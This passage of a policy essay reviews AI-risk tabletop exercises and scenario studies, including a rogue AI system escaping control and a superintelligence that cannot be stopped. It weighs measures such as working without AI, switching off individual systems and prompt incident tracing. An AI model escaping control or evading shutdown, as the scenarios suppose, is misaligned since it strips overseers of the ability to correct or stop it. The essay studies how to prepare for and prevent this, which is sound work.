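Someone must also have a duty to act. The practitioners in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey said that no institution had a mechanism for responding to a sign of lost control. CIGI's participants wanted measures of AI capability tied to agreed responses. A government worried about dependence might decide that once one provider serves half the country's hospitals, each of those hospitals has six months to demonstrate a working alternative. The 50% threshold is arbitrary, but officials can debate it calmly before any provider reaches it.

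### Whether anyone rehearses all three domains

None of these exercises fully combines cyberspace, the Earth's surface and space. Robot Insurgency comes closest because it links computer networks to vehicles and power systems, but its published scenario does not include satellites. CIGI's list of the areas AI will affect leaves out space, and the detailed sections of the practitioners' survey cover cyber security, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* draws on meetings about how AI risks interact across biology, cyber operations, nuclear stability and military decisions. It partly avoids the habit of studying one field at a time, but it focuses on kinds of threat rather than on shared cables, power supplies and satellites.

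The omission could lead players to the wrong answer. In Robot Insurgency, players considered it safe to isolate suspect data centres regardless of who had attacked. But if one of those data centres steers satellites away from collisions, or runs a port that supplies the army, isolating it causes a second emergency. RAND could test this by adding a satellite operator and a port manager to the game and having satellite timing fail in the second turn. Some groups could play with the timing failure and others without it, to show which decisions change.

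### Decisions that survive every scenario

Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort policies into "no regrets" actions, which should help in all or several of their futures, and "necessary bets", which prevent the worst outcome in one of them. They advise governments to start on both kinds as soon as possible because the stakes are so high. Some of the bets conflict, so a government can prepare for them but cannot fully carry them all out at once. For AI Stall, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest removing regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption, while for Precarious Precipice they suggest international limits on how far society automates.

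The ability to work without AI holds up best across the scenarios. In a stall, it protects hospitals and ports from ordinary outages. On the precipice, it preserves skills that people would otherwise lose. It limits the harm if rival powers attack each other's data centres. It would also help if an AI system escaped control, because a government might have to shut down much of the internet itself. Jackson and the Robot Insurgency players also wanted such fallbacks, but Jackson and some of the players work with RAND, so their support is not fully independent.

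Being able to switch off one system without stopping everything around it does nearly as well. Jackson points out that a data centre may hold many customers' systems, and its operator may struggle to tell which one is causing the problem. Better tools for finding and switching off that system would help against a criminal, a faulty update or a rogue agent. Prompt incident reporting would also help, as would a team that can quickly trace an attack. Tracing it quickly might also stop a government from retaliating against the wrong country.

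None of these measures would be enough in the Rogue ASI scenario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it would most likely be too late to stop a superintelligence once it could outthink humanity, so governments would have to prevent the scenario beforehand, through an agreement that included at least the United States and China. Exercises can't settle whether a government should seek such an agreement, because that depends on how likely it thinks the scenario is and how much growth it would give up to avoid it.
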